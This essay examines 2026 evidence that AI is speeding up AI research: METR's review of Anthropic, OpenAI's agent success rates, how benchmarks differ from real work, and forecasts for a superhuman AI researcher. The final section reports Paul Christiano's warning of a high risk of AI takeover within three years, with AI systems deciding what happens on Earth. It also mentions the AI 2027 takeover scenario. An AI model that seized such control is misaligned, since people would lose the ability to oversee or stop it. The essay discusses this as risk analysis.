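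METR's estimate also depends on how it analysed the data, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 across different choices. It was 1.4 when METR included all developers. A company that is behind can improve faster than the leaders because others have already shown what works. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, thinks much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration was this kind of catching up. So 1.9 may fairly measure one company's year but overstate how much the whole field has sped up.

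METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but only on well-specified tasks. It would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The earlier pace may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration, and the index favours tasks that are easy to check. METR saw no obstacle that would stop progress within 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the study and wasn't confident.

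Readers can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR was free to publish its conclusions. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks". His reason for the secrecy is plausible, but the public has to rely on the judgement of a few METR researchers, who disagreed among themselves on some points.

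### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share had grown since.

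The public evidence for the 80 percent is weak. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these estimates very little weight because staff had put little effort into them and because individual gains don't translate into equal gains for the whole company. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that its staff survey had too few participants and poorly framed questions. In a separate survey by METR (2026), AI users reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

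Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) concludes that coding agents must have at least doubled what a researcher gets done, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. In a simple model where code accounts for a third of a researcher's output, eight times as much code doubles that output (8^(1/3) = 2). Others at METR disagree with Kwa, and AI-written code can easily be longer than necessary.

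Twice as much work per researcher is still much less than METR's conclusion seems to require. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but didn't take part in the study, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. AI gets more capable through more computing power and better algorithms, and researchers speed up only the algorithms. If each normally contributes half of the growth, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

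Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the company has no more computing power than it would have had anyway, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Tripling the pace therefore takes nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that it would take about ten times as much, as if each researcher did ten days' work every day.

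The table applies the same reasoning to smaller gains, leaving out the used-up ideas.

| Gain in researchers' labour | Pace of algorithmic progress | Pace of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.1 times |

Kwa's twofold gain would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face incident, had expected for 2026, according to Zvi. Kwa's figure doesn't contradict METR's, because it is a minimum for the spring and the models have improved since. But a rise in the gain from twofold to tenfold in about half a year would be extraordinary. Anyone who finds it hard to believe has reason to doubt either that progress doubled or that AI caused most of the change.

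Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of the acceleration to companies raising their budgets and other resources more quickly. They don't settle how much AI itself contributed. Their analysis conflicts with METR's less than it seems to, because METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute, and companies can also spend more on staff, experiments and AI agents. Any speedup from agents could be credited to either spending or AI, since companies pay for the agents and the agents do the work.

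If the acceleration comes from rising spending, it should fade when the company can't raise its budget so quickly, but if it comes from agents getting more useful for the same money, it could continue on a flat budget.

The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. His Overcoming Bias post *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* lists other explanations for METR's result, including a one-time jump, training aimed at the benchmarks, and a shift of computing power towards reinforcement learning. A one-time jump is hard to exclude with a single year of data. If an index normally gains 15 points a year and a new method adds 13 points once, the index gains 28 points that year and 15 the next. Several internal models in a row make a one-time jump less likely but don't rule it out.

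Hanson also doubts that faster gains in mathematics and programming would change society much, because AI has made little progress in most other jobs. That is a good reason to expect slower economic effects than one might infer from METR's figure, but a weaker reason to expect AI research to slow down, since so much of that research is programming.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, which the company reaches when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. The estimate of 1.9 has too wide an interval to show whether the company has reached it.

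### AI's share of the work at OpenAI

OpenAI has published much more of its data. In September, its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

A November update, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), tracks the agents' monthly success rate. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports the main figures. From March to October, the rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents completed 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing software to run finished models.

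Some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over, an effect OpenAI warns about. If half of an agent's tasks were monitoring and half were writing that software, it would succeed 52 percent of the time. If the mix changed to 80 percent monitoring, its success rate would rise to 68 percent even if the agent were no better at either task.

The median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, up from $1,500 in September, and the heaviest users used about $23,000 worth. These figures show how much OpenAI relies on agents, but a researcher can spend ten times as much on agents without learning ten times as much. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than measures like these.

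*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) describes other results from the November update, which suggest a more modest effect than at Anthropic. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their best coding agents, and the median answer was 40 percent of their team or 30 percent of its computing power. If they were right, 60 people with agents are worth about as much as 100 without them, a gain of two thirds per person. Staff also credited people with most of the main ideas behind OpenAI's latest models, though some who worked on pretraining had developed ideas together with an agent. OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI estimates a rise of 14 points a year from late 2024.

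The question about giving up colleagues is hypothetical, and people may value their colleagues for more than their output. The two indexes also cover different periods and perhaps different tests. Still, 16.4 points is only 17 percent more than 14, so OpenAI's data show no sign of a doubling like Anthropic's. Either Anthropic has found something that OpenAI hasn't, or part of Anthropic's acceleration was catching up.

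### Why benchmarks and real work disagree

METR's time horizons also suggest fast progress. Its January 2026 update, Time Horizon 1.1, put the doubling time at 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. *METR Time Horizons* puts growth at about ten times a year, up from about three times before 2024. It also forecast that the pace would drop in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets. Most later estimates put the doubling time at around four months.

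METR can't say what happened after that, because its tasks are no longer hard enough to measure the best models. In the spring, it estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

Naam argues that such figures are badly misleading about real work. He found that the tasks agents complete 80 percent of the time are about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes long at Google. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools.

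For comparison, he used a rule of thumb that the 80 percent time horizon doubles with every five points on the ECI. By that rule, OpenAI's models should have managed tasks 33 times as long, or almost nine hours, and Google's should have managed tasks 41 times as long, or about six hours. He also found that OpenAI's actual horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted, so the gap is widening.

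Both sets of measurements can be correct. A benchmark needs tasks that a computer can score, so each one has a clear goal and comes with everything needed to reach it. A real research task might be to find out why a training run behaved strangely, and the agent may not know what counts as strange, where the records are, or who changed the settings.

The two kinds of measurement also differ in whose time they count. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes generally skilled programmers, and an expert who already knows the project can be up to ten times as fast. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes might therefore take one of METR's programmers 160 minutes, which would reduce the gap at OpenAI from a factor of 33 to about three.

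The choice of an 80 percent success threshold also matters. Suppose 15 percent of real tasks fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as missing permissions. An agent would then have to complete 94 percent of the remaining tasks to succeed 80 percent of the time overall, and it may manage that only when the tasks are very short.

A rough calculation shows how much this affects the trend. Fitting the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses for its mathematics index to OpenAI's four success rates, with length on a logarithmic scale, gives a 50 percent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 10 minutes in October. That is one doubling every five months, not far from the benchmark trend. The same curves put the 80 percent horizon at 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, hardly any growth at all. (The 80 percent figures lie far outside the data, so the match with Naam's 16 minutes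 is partly luck.)

On this reading, agents have become much better at long tasks but not much more dependable on short ones. METR's benchmark once showed something similar. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model set a record with a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent success, but that its 80 percent horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models.

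Unreliable agents can still speed up research if people can check their work quickly. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, an agent succeeds half the time, and checking its answer takes 20 minutes. Trying the agent first takes the researcher 110 minutes on average, which saves 70 minutes. If checking took 90 minutes, it would save no time. METR found that Anthropic's acceleration comes mainly from this kind of assistance rather than from agents working alone, so Naam's figures don't refute that acceleration. They are stronger evidence against forecasts that AI will soon do months of research without supervision.

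### Forecasts for 2027 and later

METR's report led several forecasters to bring their dates forward. The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario of rapid AI takeover in 2025, made the biggest change. It forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, roughly the point at which a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI.

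On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this would probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. Lifland's median had been about 2030. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

The table compares these forecasts with others from 2026. Metaculus is a prediction site open to anyone, and the Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts.

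| Forecaster | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Zvi, November | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% for 2027 |
| Metaculus, July | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
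| Metaculus, July | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May | AGI | Median of 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

Lifland and colleagues reached their dates by extending several trends. Recent growth in AI's "research taste", its ability to pick promising ideas and experiments, gave July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures for how much research its models lead gave late 2027, and the productivity gains that staff report gave mid-2028. These estimates rely heavily on data from the same company, so they support one another less than they seem to.

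Less than three months before METR's result, even the most aggressive version of their detailed model gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November. They kept the model but threw out every simulated future that didn't match METR's estimate. The remaining simulations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher at February 2027, or later if they also had to match a slower pace in May.

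A surprise like this can mean that the model was wrong, that the measurement was wrong, or that something unlikely happened. Suppose, using invented numbers, that METR would have reported such a figure 80 percent of the time if it were true and 10 percent of the time if it were false. The chance that the figure is true would then rise from 4 percent to only 25 percent. To be confident in it, a forecaster has to think either that METR is very unlikely to be wrong or that the old model gave such a figure too low a probability from the start. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in the model but reached no strong conclusions.

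Zvi thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is less likely than not, "but not so far under 50%". Assuming AI development doesn't slow down, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He criticises people who now expect superintelligence in 2027, and thinks many of them should have changed their minds months earlier because AI companies had been reporting much the same thing.

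The Forecasting Research Institute's median forecast for AGI, 2050, seems out of line with other forecasts. It uses a demanding definition, under which AI has to be better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. Together with the median of 2050, that implies roughly a 40 percent chance by mid-century.

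But the definition can't explain most of the disagreement. AI that automates all white-collar work would have to meet nearly the same standard, and Lifland and colleagues think it could easily arrive before 2028. The survey's timing probably explains some of the gap, since the experts answered in April and May, before the summer's incidents and METR's report. But the Metaculus forecasters also answered before METR's report, and their date for general AI was 18 years earlier. The institute has noted that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

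The forecasts for 2027 also assume that companies won't delay development, which may not hold. Anthropic has already postponed pretraining of its next leading model. If that delay gets longer, or other companies follow, a superhuman researcher might not appear in 2027 even if Lifland and colleagues judged the technology correctly.

### Christiano's lectures

In November 2026, Paul Christiano, the best-known advocate of a gradual takeoff, gave three public lectures on the risk of an AI takeover. He began with what he called his most important sentence: "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems would decide what happens on Earth as people do now, and that anyone trying to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen fighting the US military. He thinks most of the risk is more than a year away but sees some even in the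 next six to 12 months.

He knows of no quantitative model that could estimate the probability of a takeover and no set of similar past events to compare it with, so any estimate is subjective. He thinks a takeover would be about 50% likely if people developed AI in the fastest and easiest way. He hopes the actual risk is much lower because people won't develop it that way, but he still considers it exceptionally high under realistic policies.

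Christiano is on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and led safety work at the US government's main AI agency until 2026, though he gave the lectures as an individual. His unusual access to the field makes his alarm worth taking seriously, but it doesn't let others check his estimate.

Christiano's new view still doesn't require a sudden jump in capability, because AI can smoothly speed up AI research over the next year or two, as he expects. But the view fits badly with the economic test he proposed in 2018, which requires world output to double over four years. Output is growing far too slowly to complete that doubling by 2029, so a takeover within three years would almost certainly come first. His forecast is now much closer to Yudkowsky's 2021 objection that the economy might look ordinary until very late.
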